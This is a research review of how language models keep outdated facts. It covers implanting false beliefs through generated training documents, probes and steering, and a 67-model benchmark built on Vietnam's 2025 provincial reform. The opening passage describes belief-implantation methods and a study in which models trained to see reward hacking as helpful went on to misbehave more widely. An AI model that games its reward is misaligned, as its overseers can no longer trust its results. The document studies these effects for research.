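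To test robustness, the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the false fact over four turns. False facts given in the system prompt lost most of their effect, and those edited in with AlphaEdit held up poorly. Models trained on documents mostly held to the false facts, except for some of the most implausible ones, and some tried to convince Claude. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise found that facts implanted through documents withstood push-back better than facts in the prompt, even with a model specially trained to believe its prompt.

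A second language model graded these replies, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. The published rates therefore compare only old answers with new ones, and replies that fitted neither fact don't count against a method.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. The researchers trained one to separate true from false statements on general topics, then applied it to the implanted facts. After the model had been trained on documents, the probe usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false. This differs from the multi-verse state, in which the model accepts both.

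The system prompt had the same effect on the probe without changing the weights, so the original facts must still have been stored in that case. The probe evidently measures what the model currently treats as true, which can change without any loss of the old fact, so this result doesn't prove that the old facts were replaced.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 untouched facts. They trained probes specifically to find the false facts and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes could still identify most of the implanted false facts. The exceptions had all been implanted by training on documents. They were all of the facts about events after the training text ended, and three of the five that contradicted recent events. The facts about later events had no earlier answer to replace, so only the other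 three are comparable to a successful update. No linear probe of this kind could tell those three from genuine knowledge. The probes did not test whether the old facts remained.

Variety in the documents seems to matter a lot. With the total fixed at 40,000, training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. This may be part of why the models of Davidson and colleagues, trained on ten paraphrases per fact, kept confirming the old answers. The varied documents also tend to rule out alternatives. One training conversation calls 450°F the definitive temperature for cakes, whereas no sentence about a new cure said the old one was wrong. Nobody has yet tested the effects of variety and of ruling out alternatives separately.

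The method is expensive for routine updates. Models typically adopted the false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and generating the full set of documents with Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80 per fact. The method's effects are also limited. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained models on about 56,000 documents describing a world where reward hacking, or cheating on how a task is scored, counted as helpful for AI safety. Models that learned to cheat still went on to misbehave more widely.

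*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that a model may only be pretending that an implanted fact is true. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling a model that had not been trained on a false fact to pretend it was true. The model did well on open questions, but when told to examine its own reasoning, it gave up the false fact much more readily than the trained models did, so the trained models were probably not pretending.

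Their transcripts still show that old facts can survive this training. A Qwen3-32B model trained on the cake documents noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, then settled on 450°F. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. In the second case, a different kind of question was enough to bring back the old fact.

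## Models that hold both facts and prefer the older one

Most of the experiments so far updated a finished model and then tested whether it still gave the old answer. But if a fact changed before the model's original training text ends, that text may contain both answers. Hossain and colleagues looked for cases where a model can produce the newer answer but still favours the older one. They found some, but far fewer than the models' overall preference for old answers would suggest.

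### Separating a conflict from a missing fact

The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, company chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each predecessor had served at least 180 days, so that text naming them had time to build up. The researchers tested four base models: two from the Qwen-2.5 family, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

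Each change has two prompts. The plain one asks "Who is the president of France?", and the other adds a date cue, as in "As of 2013, who was the president of France?", with a date from the successor's term. If m is the margin averaged over tokens, the model has a conflict when

m(plain question) < 0 and m(question with cue) > 0

In these cases, the model ranks the old answer above the new one unless the prompt includes the date. Hossain and colleagues call this parametric temporal conflict because both facts are in the model's parameters, or weights. Their definition requires the new answer to lead clearly when the date is included, but their count includes cases where it leads by any margin.

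A model with no information about either person could meet both conditions by chance. To exclude such cases, the researchers apply a threshold of −3 per token to the new answer under the cue. They treat the records this filter removes as facts the model hasn't learned.

Averaging over tokens weakens this filter because it favours long names. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1% and each of the others 95%. The average log probability is about −1.8, so the record passes, although the model would almost never start to write that name. The filter also tests only the new answer, so it doesn't show whether the model knew the old one.

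### Why the two rates are so far apart

The first two rows of the table cover all 8,746 records. The last row gives the conflicts that passed the filter as a share of all the records on which the model preferred the old answer without a cue.

| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer preferred, no cue | 53.0% | 54.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Old answer preferred, with cue | 52.5% | 52.4% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
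| Records that pass the filter | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Conflicts among records that pass | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Number of these conflicts | 101 | 248 | 481 | 596 |
| Conflicts as a share of old-answer wins | 2% | 5% | 10% | 13% |

An outdated-preference rate of 53–54% is only slightly above the roughly 50% that a model would score if it knew neither name. The records include many obscure posts, and the models probably know little about a large part of them. On others they correctly favour the new holder, which offsets the cases where they favour the old one.

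Only 2–13% of the cases where the old answer wins are proven conflicts, in which the model holds both facts. Some of the rest may also be conflicts, because a model may favour the old fact too strongly for the cue to reverse it, or because the filter may have excluded a few new facts that the model does know. For most of them, though, there is no evidence that the model ever learned who took over, and the simpler explanation is that it didn't.

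Even some of the proven conflicts may be due to chance effects of wording. The cue, a date from the successor's term, changes the old answer's share of wins by only 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Before filtering, it switched the preference from the old answer to the new one on 2.4% of records for the smaller Qwen model and 7.3% for Llama. Given the totals, it must also have switched the preference from new to old on about 1.9% and 2.8% of records. A date from the successor's term should not favor the predecessor, so these reversals suggest how often a change of wording alone switches the preference when the two answers are nearly tied. At that rate, chance could account for most of the smaller Qwen model's unfiltered conflicts and about two-fifths of Llama's.

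Conflicts are more common where a model is likely to know both people. Heads of state had the highest rate in every model, from 7% to 24% of records before filtering. For the three larger models, the rate was highest for changes made in 2020 and 2021. Those successors had been in the role long enough to appear in the training text, but their predecessors still dominated it.

The models rarely had conflicts on the same facts. Of the 1,287 facts with an unfiltered conflict in at least one model, only six had one in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, and the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues tentatively infer from this that similar training dates matter more than a shared design. But Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts to share. If each model's conflicts were spread at random, Mistral and Llama would share about 39 and the Qwen models about 8. Both pairs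 share roughly five times that many, so the comparison favours neither explanation.

### Bringing out the new answer

The next table shows how often each intervention made the new answer win on the filtered conflicts.

| Intervention | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date before the question | 61% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Instruction to give the most up-to-date fact | 42% | 28% | 15% | 19% |
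| Activation patching, best layer | 72% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| Edit along the learned direction | 52% | 62% | 29% | 38% |
| Edit along a random direction | 26% | 18% | 24% | 31% |

The first row measures how often a conflict found with one date cue also appears with another. A record counts as a conflict only if a date cue makes the new answer win, so the row would be 100% if the test used the same wording. It is lower because the definition uses "As of 2013, who was the president of France?", while this test uses "In 2013: Who is the president of France?"

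The 61–81% is weaker evidence than it sounds that the models hold the newer facts, because the researchers had already selected records on which a date helped. But the rate is far above that of a random edit, so most of the conflicts don't depend on one exact phrasing. A useful control would be to add a date from the predecessor's term. If "In 2010:" also produced the later president's name, the model would be responding to the presence of a date rather than to the specific date.

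#### Activation patching

The researchers used patching to test where in the model the cue takes effect. They took the state of the last prompt token at one layer when the question included the cue, copied it into the run on the plain question, and checked which answer won. Xie and colleagues had also copied one token's state at one layer between runs, using edited models.

Swapping had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers but worked in a broad band near the top. In Mistral, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, this band was layers 18 to 31. So the effect of the date reaches the end of the prompt in the later layers. In the three larger models, the swap at the best layer raised the new answer's log-probability and lowered the old one's.

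The high flip rates are less informative because Llama's best layer was its last, where the model has almost nothing left to compute before it picks the first token of its answer. Copying the vector there nearly copies the model's prediction under the cue, which by definition favored the new answer. The experiment therefore shows where the date's influence arrives, but it doesn't locate a stored preference for the old fact.

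#### A single direction

For the last two rows, the researchers averaged the change that the cue makes to the residual stream:

Δ = average of [h(question with cue) − h(plain question)]

They computed one Δ for each type of office and added a multiple of it to the plain question's vector, h′ = h + αΔ. As a control, they used a random vector of the same length.

Edits along the learned direction flipped 29–62% of conflicts, compared with 18–31% for random edits, but the gap varied by model. The learned direction worked twice as often as the random one in the smaller Qwen model and about three and a half times as often in the larger one. In Mistral and Llama, the gap was only 5 and 7 percentage points. Random edits still flipped many conflicts, which again suggests that the models often only slightly prefer one answer over the other.

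For this comparison, the researchers computed the directions partly from the records they tested. On held-out subjects, the edit still flipped 32–54% of conflicts, though they report no random control for those subjects. The edit also changed 15–21% of the model's choices on records without a conflict, while putting a date in front of the question changed only 2–7% of them.

The results support the idea that a modest push can switch the preference for some facts, as reweighting predicts. They don't show that the preference is located in a particular part of the model or depends specifically on dates. The same direction worked at least as well when added in layer 2 or 3, where patching has almost no effect. Another direction worked about as well and was computed without any date cue, from the difference between questions where the model favoured the new holder and questions where it had a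 conflict.

### Outdated in free answers, right in multiple choice

All these rates come from forced choices in base models, which seldom wrote either name when answering freely. The evolveQA benchmark from *When Facts Change* tests chat models on answers they write themselves. Its 922 questions come from announcements by the cloud services AWS and Azure and from World Health Organization (WHO) reports on disease outbreaks. One question is how many AWS regions support a search product called Kendra. The correct answer was first 4, then 5, then 7. For each of the 12 models, the benchmark counts as correct the answer that was current when the model's training text ended, so a model isn't marked down for missing later changes.

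Another language model graded the free-form answers as current, outdated or wrong. Between 23% and 55% were outdated, depending on the model and the subject, and 12–51% were current. On multiple-choice questions, the models picked the current answer 53–76% of the time.

The researchers then checked how each model answered the multiple-choice version of the questions to which it had given an outdated answer. On average, the models chose the right option for 32% of these questions on WHO reports, 41% on Azure and 45% on AWS. The researchers conclude that the models hold the newer facts but fail to recall them unaided.

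The paper doesn't state clearly what these are percentages of, but they are more likely shares of the outdated answers than of all questions. If they were shares of all questions, the models would have picked the right option for at least 90% of the facts on which they had given outdated answers, well above their accuracy on the whole benchmark.

Guessing could then explain many of them. The paper doesn't give the number of options either. With four, a model guessing at random would be right 25% of the time, and the results would mean that it recognised the newer answer for about 10% of the outdated WHO facts and 27% of the AWS ones. With three, these figures would drop to zero and 18%. A model can also make an informed guess, because limits and region counts for cloud services tend to grow, so the largest number will often be right.

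Assuming that models guess evenly among the options may also overstate how often they guess the new answer. The question writer used earlier correct answers as wrong options where possible, so a model that hasn't learned the change should favor the old answer it has just given and pick the new one less often than chance. Questions about changes made after a model's training text ended would show how often it guesses the new answer, because any correct answers to those questions must be guesses.

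Some of the "outdated" answers may still be correct, because part of the benchmark concerns additions, such as a second way for Kendra to look up user permissions, that leave the earlier answer valid. Accuracy was usually lower on questions where the new fact rules out the old one and the old answer is among the options. For GPT-4.1-mini on AWS, it fell from 63% to 48%.

Adding a current date to the open question changed accuracy by less than five points in either direction, which gives little support to reweighting here. Naming the product, topic and attribute raised accuracy by up to 11 points. For these facts, models may have more trouble finding the right memory than choosing between two dated ones. Another possibility is that text about service limits rarely states a date, so the model has nothing to connect the cue with.

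### Do old facts win because more text states them?

A long-serving leader appears in far more text than a new one. There is a simple reason why this should matter. A model trained to predict text does best when the probability it gives each name matches how often that name comes next in the training text. If it has seen n_old sentences that complete an undated question with the old answer and n_new with the new one, its ideal margin is

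m = ln(n_new / n_old)

If 900 sentences name Starmer and 100 name Burnham, the margin without a date is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, so the old answer is more likely. If the sentences dated August 2026 name Burnham 95 times and Starmer 5 times, the margin with that date is ln 19, or about +2.9. The two margins conflict even though the model has learned both facts and predicts its training text perfectly.

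Several studies link how often a fact appears in pretraining data to how well a model learns it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how closely a linear formula captures a relation inside OLMo models. The score correlated more with how often the subject and object appeared together (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Both results are correlations, and neither comes from comparing an old answer with a new one.

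In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored models against the answers for every year. Llama-2-70B matched the 2019 answers best, although its training text runs to September 2022.

They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions that it already had some chance of getting right, paired with their 2022 answers. On test questions from other Wikipedia pages, its F1 score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9. The fine-tuning data can't have supplied these answers directly, so the model must have already held at least some of them but given older ones instead. Putting the year and a few examples in the prompt worked almost as well, at 27.4. Training on answers from random years didn't shift the model towards recent ones, so practice with the question format is unlikely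 to explain the gain.

Part of the problem was still that the model had learned some newer facts weakly or not at all. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the model to different years, the 2019 copy scored higher on 2019 than the 2022 copy did on 2022. They suspect that the training text contained too little about recent events, but they left studying that text for later work.

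Hossain and colleagues test the frequency explanation only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. They could also test it using the dates of the predecessor's term, which each record includes. If frequency matters, conflicts should be more common after long terms than after short ones.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a single year from 2017 to 2024. They measured how much the probability of each exam question and its answer varied across the eight. Six other models found the items that varied more no easier early in training, but by the end their accuracy on those items was 7.3 points higher on average. Uneven coverage across the years therefore needn't stop a model from learning something. But the gap fell to 1.4 points after adjusting for difficulty,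 and the answers to these exam questions never change.

A direct test of whether frequency explains the preference would have to control how often each answer appears. Researchers could keep the number of appearances of the old answer fixed, vary the number for the new one across training sets, and record when the model's preference switches. They would also need to shuffle the order of the text, since the new answer would otherwise come later in training. None of the studies described here isolates frequency in this way, so it remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

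### Detecting changed facts and detecting conflicts

If developers could detect conflicts from a model's internal state, they could add a date or a search only where needed. Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect these conflicts, but it largely failed. They measured its AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen conflict higher than a randomly chosen record without one, so 0.5 is chance. On subjects the probe had not seen, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66.

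*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.80 to 0.93 for a linear probe on six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Methods based on a model's uncertainty or consistency scored near chance. An earlier version of the paper, titled *The Geometry of Forgetting*, gave 0.83 to 0.95 for the probe.

The two probes detect different things. Elbadry and colleagues label a question as changed if the correct office-holder took over after the model's training text ended, so in their positive cases the model can't have learned the new fact from that text. Hossain and colleagues label a question by how the model responds to two prompts, and their positive cases are facts the model seems to have learned.

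The categories Elbadry and colleagues use to sort the answers show the difference most clearly. The last column gives the range across the six models, each tested on 3,511 questions.

| Label | Whom the model names | Did the correct holder take over after training ended? | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | The correct holder | No | 261–763 |
| Anachronism | Someone who had left office before training ended | No | 130–545 |
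| Stale recall | Someone who had left office before training ended | Yes | 18–190 |
| Obsolete-current | The holder when training ended | Yes | 19–165 |

A further label, confabulation, covers names that match nobody on the list of holders.

Stale recall covers only answers that were already out of date when the model's training text ended. If that text ends in June 2026 and the model names Starmer as the current prime minister, the answer is obsolete-current, because he was still in office then. "Sunak" would be stale recall, because he had already left office.

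Hossain and colleagues' conflicts are most like anachronisms, where the model could have learned the right answer but names a past holder. Elbadry and colleagues label anachronisms as unchanged, and their probe accordingly gives them negative scores on average in all six models, while stale recall gets positive scores. A probe can therefore do well on Elbadry and colleagues' task and still miss every conflict of the kind Hossain and colleagues describe.

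Hossain and colleagues' labels are also noisier. If the model's preference is slight in many conflicts and depends on wording, its state may contain little for a probe to detect. Consistent with this, their probe did worst on the smaller Qwen model, where the cue reversed nearly as many preferences in the wrong direction as in the right one.

A model's state can reveal a change that happened after its training, perhaps because it contains information that predicts one, such as how long the holder had served or when the next election was due. Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal reflects the information each model holds and not just the question. They gave pairs of models identical questions about offices that changed hands between the two training cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time.

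This doesn't rule out the question itself as the source of the signal. Each model has its own probe, trained on labels that follow that model's cutoff, so two probes could learn different dates from the same kind of information. A stricter check would be to train a probe on the newer model's states with the older model's labels. If that probe worked equally well, the signal wouldn't be specific to what the older model knows.

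The probe may still be useful, since confidence is a poor indicator of stale recall. A cutoff that flagged the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of stale recalls, and 31% of stale recalls had higher confidence than the typical correct answer.

Elbadry and colleagues also tried to change the answers by pushing the residual stream along a direction that separates stale recalls from correct answers. This lowered the logit of the outdated name by 1.7 to 6.5 and raised that of the current holder by up to 4.0, but by only 0.03 in Llama-2. The current holder took office after training ended, so the rise can't come from recovering a stored new fact. The model may instead have associated the person with the office as a likely successor.

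## Vietnam's 2025 provincial reform as a test of 67 models

The conflicts in the previous section came from base models that rarely wrote either name, so they don't show what current chatbots would tell users. In November 2026, Phan and Nguyen published a test of 67 models, most of them commercial, that write their own answers. All the changed facts in the test come from Vietnam's redrawing of its provinces. Most of the models that knew about the reform still gave the old province when asked a plain question about an old address. Including a date in the question often led them to give the new one.

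### One reform, thousands of changed facts

On 12 June 2025, 461 of the 465 deputies present in Vietnam's National Assembly voted to reduce the number of provincial-level units from 63 to 34, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam now has 34 provincial-level administrative units* (2025). Eleven stayed as they were, and the other 52 merged in twos and threes into 23 new ones. According to UNDP's *Local Budget Disclosure in the Context of Administrative Boundary Rearrangement in 2025* (2025), a two-tier system of government replaced the three-tier one on 1 July 2025, with no districts between the province and the commune. The reform abolished 696 districts and reduced 10,035 communes and urban wards (all called wards here) to 3,321.

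Every postal address therefore lost its district, and many also changed province. A house that was in Bình Dương province, for example, is now in Ho Chi Minh City.

Official tables supply both the old and the new answers. Phan and Nguyen started with a conversion table from the National Statistics Office and compared it with someone else's mapping, built from a government portal. The two matched on 10,564 of the table's 10,565 pairs of old and new wards. Where they differed, the legal texts showed that the official table had three wrong codes and one missing pair. A program then put the names into fixed question templates, which avoids a weakness of EvolvingQA, where GPT-3.5 had to decide what had changed.

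The full benchmark has 7,995 questions. It groups the questions about individual wards by whether the ward changed and whether its province changed, and uses the wards that the reform left alone as controls. Seven small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and no knowledge of the reform, show why controls are needed. Where neither the ward nor its province had changed, they answered 73–91% of the questions correctly. Where both had changed, they answered 0–1% correctly, and 88–95% of their answers were outdated. These outdated answers are cases of absence, because the models had never learned the new map. However, the control questions are easy. Each contains the name it asks for, so a model can answer correctly without knowing any Vietnamese geography.

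### Which models knew about the reform

The main test uses "absorbed" wards, whose old province merged into one with a different name. For example, one question is which province Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu is in. The answer was Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, the province named in the question, until 30 June 2025, and has been Ho Chi Minh City since then. The basic set has 80 absorbed wards and, as controls, 40 wards whose province kept its name. Each question has three versions: a plain one, one starting with "as of" and a month after the reform, and one starting with "after the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units".

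Twenty of the 67 models passed the test for knowing about the reform. To pass, a model had to name only the new province for at least half of the absorbed wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. The true number may be higher, because Phan and Nguyen excluded three models that returned too many empty answers, and two of those would have passed on the answers they gave. Of the 26 models the researchers ran on their own or rented machines, only Muse-Glimmer-30B passed. Nine of the 20 that passed are Claude models from Anthropic, so the group is less varied than its size suggests.

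Some models may pass this test partly by guessing. When a question mentions a reorganisation, a model can guess a likely neighbouring province. MiniMax-M3 failed the test but still gave the right new province 43% of the time when the question named the reform. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two MiMo models that also seemed to guess were right for at most 8% of wards. A correct answer to the dated question is therefore better evidence that a model learned about the reform.

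The models that passed often got little right beyond the provinces. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer correctly named the new province for 68–84% of absorbed wards, but the new ward for at most 4% of renamed wards.

### Plain and dated questions

Of the 20 models with knowledge of the reform, 14 gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions. The other six did so for 24–55%, including Claude Opus 5.5 (52%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (51%) and Grok-4.7 (41%). Muse-Glimmer had the highest rate (55%), but its chat template, the fixed text that surrounds every conversation, helped by stating today's date. Without that text, it gave only the new province for 9% of the wards and only the old one for 89%.

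Adding a date to the question changed most of these answers. Six models gave only the new province for every absorbed ward when the question started with "as of" and the month, and eight did so when it named the reform. For 16 of the 20 models, the rates for the two versions were within 13 percentage points of each other. The table shows the share of absorbed wards for which each of the other four gave only the new province. The plain-question figures for the first three are calculated from the reported gains.

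| Model | Plain question | With a date | With the reform named | Old province alone, with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 45% | 68% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 20% | 78% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 14% | 60% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | at most 10% | 50% | 65% | at most 19% |

A date could also make a model answer as if any place had changed province. The 40 control wards test for this. When the prompt included a date or mentioned the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some unchanged wards in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on the controls fell by 18–21 points. For GPT-6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Sonnet, Opus and Fable versions of Claude, accuracy on the provinces of unchanged places changed by at most three points. In those models, the date seems to bring out knowledge of which places changed.

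After a pilot with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suggested the effect, but before scoring the final questions, Phan and Nguyen wrote down the test for knowing the reform, the limits for the controls and a criterion for dependence on a cue. To meet that criterion, a model's score had to rise by at least 30 points when the reform was named. All 19 hosted models that knew the reform met it, with gains of 48 to 100 points. Muse-Glimmer gained only 17 because its template already supplied a date. Phan and Nguyen chose all the other analyses later, including the separate count of answers that give only the old province.

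The results are consistent with reweighting, and they show that the conflicts the previous section found in log-probabilities also appear in the answers models write. They also add a test that the earlier evidence lacked, using a date from before the change. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, every model tested gave only the old province for 80–100% of absorbed wards. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 6% without a date, so it had learned the new map without losing the old one. It also named the old province when the question left it out, so copying from the question can't fully explain the result.

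Two of the 11 models reacted to any date in the question, even one before the reform. When the question included "as of January 2025", the other nine gave only the old province for 88–100% of the wards, but GPT-6-Luna and HY4 did so for 45–46%.

A date helped far more here than in evolveQA, the benchmark from *When Facts Change*, perhaps because reports of Vietnam's reform usually mention when it took effect.

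### Answers that name both provinces

The headline rate counts an answer as correct only if it gives the new province alone. This lowers the scores of Claude models, which often name both. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province for 2% of the plain questions, but in 70% of its answers it named the old province and then added that it had changed. In total, 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, and 14% gave only the old one.

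Claude Opus 4.8's results show how much the scoring rule matters for the dated question. Adding the date raised its score by only 14 points, yet the share of its answers that named only the old province fell from 92% to 10%. Another 72% of its dated answers named the old province first, in a hedged explanation that ended with the new one. A person would learn the right province from such an answer, but a program that takes the first name it finds would file the address under the old one.

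Outside the Claude family, hardly any model did this, and the highest rate was 9%, for GLM-5.3-Flash. A low score on the plain question therefore means that models in the other families mostly gave the old answer without warning that anything had changed. Across the 14 low-scoring models, the share of answers that gave only the old province ranged from 14% for Fable 5.1 to 100%.

### Does an old address ask for the old map?

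A reader could reasonably take a question about a ward in an abolished district to refer to its former province. For example, "Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu" is a defensible answer to a question that mentions Xuyên Mộc district, which no longer exists. Phan and Nguyen concede this. They also tried two other kinds of question and analysed both after the fact.

In the first test, the question included only a ward and district whose combination occurs once in the country, without the old province. Models could no longer copy the old province from the question, but they still gave it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered with only the old province 98% of the time, and 19 of the 20 models gave only the new one for at most 11% of the wards.

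When the question left out the province, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of new-only answers fell from 52% to at most 11%, possibly because the longer version hinted at the reform. Asking for the province in a question that already contains one makes little sense unless something has changed. On the longer version, even an empty opening phrase raised the share of answers in which Opus 5.5 named the new province alone or first from 65% to 92%, so part of the effect of adding a date there is unrelated to time. On the shorter version, the empty phrase added at most eight points for any model.

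The shorter question still names an abolished district, so the second test dropped that too and used the ward's name since the reform. For 120 of these names, a ward of that name had also existed before, so both maps offered an answer. The models split:

- Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone or first for 85–93% of these wards, and only the old one for at most 1%. Asked about old addresses without the province, the same two models gave only the old province 85–96% of the time.
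- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the old province for 82%, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49%, and Muse-Glimmer without its built-in date for 57%.

The objection is therefore right about Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They answered from the map that matched the question's wording, which is sensible, even if it fails someone who types in an old address to find out where it is now. The objection doesn't explain the other three models, which often used the old map when nothing in the question required it.

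Adding the Vietnamese word for "currently" to the shorter question worked as well as adding a date for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which gave the new province alone or first in 92–100% of answers. This suggests that their difficulty with old addresses was in identifying which time the question was about.

Every prompt also told the model to answer with only the name, which might have kept it from adding a useful explanation. Without that instruction, three models wrote answers about six times as long, but 95–100% of those answers still gave only the old province.

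### Where the date must stand

Developers commonly put today's date in a chatbot's system prompt. Phan and Nguyen compared this with putting the date in the question, asking about 80 absorbed wards without naming the old province. They also compared models with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. Neither comparison was in the original plan.

Without any date, every model gave only the old province for 78–100% of the wards. When reasoning was off and the system prompt included "today is" followed by the date, 10 of 12 models still did so for 68–100%. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 5.5 (19%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (31%).

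The researchers tried each of two phrases in each place to separate the effect of position from the effect of wording. The table compares the results for eight models, with reasoning off, to the results with "today is" in the system prompt.

| Phrase and position | Effect on answers that give only the old province |
|---|---|
| "As of" in the system prompt | Fewer for three models, more for GPT-5.6-Terra |
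| "Today is" in the question | Fewer for six models, by 14 to 76 points |
| "As of" in the question | Fewer for all eight, though the change for HY4 is within the margin of error |

The same sentence worked better when it was in the question. Adding "as of" to the question helped GPT-6 most, reducing its old-only answers by 74 points. But without reasoning, seven of the eight models still gave only the old province for 10–86% of the wards even when given the date, while the eighth, Sonnet 5.5, did so for 1%.

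With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province, while Muse-Glimmer did so in 31% of its answers. Reasoning alone was not enough, since GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province for 70–78% of the wards when the date was in the system prompt instead.

The system-prompt rates also depend on the type of question. When the question included the old province, nine of the 12 models without reasoning gave only the old answer for 41–99% of the wards, and two of the other three did so for 1%.

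Many assistants can look up the date with a tool. When offered such a tool but not told to call it, five of six models never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province each time. When the models were given the tool's result, or the date in an earlier message, 69–99% of their answers still named only the old province. GPT-6-Luna applied the fetched date to most questions only when reasoning was on and it was told to call the tool.

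To explain why a model would ignore a date it has just read, Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt sets the present, while a date in the question limits what is being asked. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They compared the year a model states when asked with the year its grammar implies, which they measured by giving it phrases such as "In 2019 there" and checking whether it continued with "was" or with a present or future form.

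A small OLMo2 model trained with a year in its system prompt stated the prompt's year in 94.6% of 351 trials. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. In other models with up to 27 billion parameters, the verb tenses followed the prompt for at most 53% of the years tested. A system prompt can thus change the date a model reports without changing the associations it learned from its training text. Nobody has checked whether facts about provinces behave like verb tenses, but GPT-5.5's results fit the pattern. It could give the current date, which the researchers had not supplied, yet it always answered the plain questions with the old province.

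### Single runs, resellers and small samples

The GPT-5.5 result also exposes a problem with the undated questions, since a provider may add the date without showing it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 received the current date this way even when the system prompt was empty. Phan and Nguyen checked for hidden dates only on one reseller, OmniRoute, so other undated questions may have carried one too. A hidden date would probably make outdated answers less common, as it did in Muse-Glimmer, so the rates for truly undated questions could be higher than those reported.

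The reseller OmniRoute doesn't say who runs the models it offers. GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 kept reasoning there on nearly all questions, even though the researchers had asked for reasoning to be off. They noticed this by estimating reasoning from the number of tokens produced, and they repeated the date experiments for these two models through another service. Where they could compare access routes, the difference was small. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 41 of 80 plain questions correctly through Anthropic and 44 through the reseller.

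Most rates come from a single run. In three repeats of the plain questions, Sonnet 5.5 gave the same type of answer every time for only 56% of the wards, so its 51% describes the set as a whole, and the wards it gets right can change between runs. Even a neutral system prompt ("you are a helpful assistant") moved some rates by up to 45 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that changing only the date in the system prompt moved scores on school-level mathematics, which has nothing to do with time, by up to 14 points, and no date was better across models.

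Phan and Nguyen calculate that a set of 80 wards is large enough to detect only differences of about 20 points or more. They also did not correct for making many comparisons, so small differences between models or positions are weak evidence. The largest differences are better supported. On a wider set of 300 wards from all 29 absorbed provinces, moving the date from "today is" in the system prompt to "as of" in the question lowered the old-only rate in all six models tested, by 12 to 76 points. The study covers only one reform in one language, and it uses template questions that real users might never type.

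### Old and new passages in the prompt

Phan and Nguyen also gave 12 models text to read before the question. Seven were the small models that didn't know about the reform. The other five knew about it: Muse-Glimmer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The passages were excerpts from Vietnamese Wikipedia as it stood before and after the reform or, where no article existed, short dated texts generated from the official tables. Each passage was true at its date.

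The table gives the share of outdated answers. The first two rows cover either all 1,262 questions or only those with an old and a new passage from the same kind of source. The last row covers a separate selection of 220 questions.

| Text before the question | Seven small models | Five that knew the reform |
|---|---|---|
| New passage only | 2–19% | 0–0.8% |
| Old and new passages of the same kind | 14–30% | 0–5% |
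| New Wikipedia excerpt, old generated text | 32–62% | 1–16% |

With the new passage alone, the small models answered 71–98% of the questions correctly, so most of them could find the answer in the text. They gave the old answer much more often when the old passage was added. They had no memory of the new map to counter the old passage, and stating each passage's date lowered the rate of old answers by at most four percentage points.

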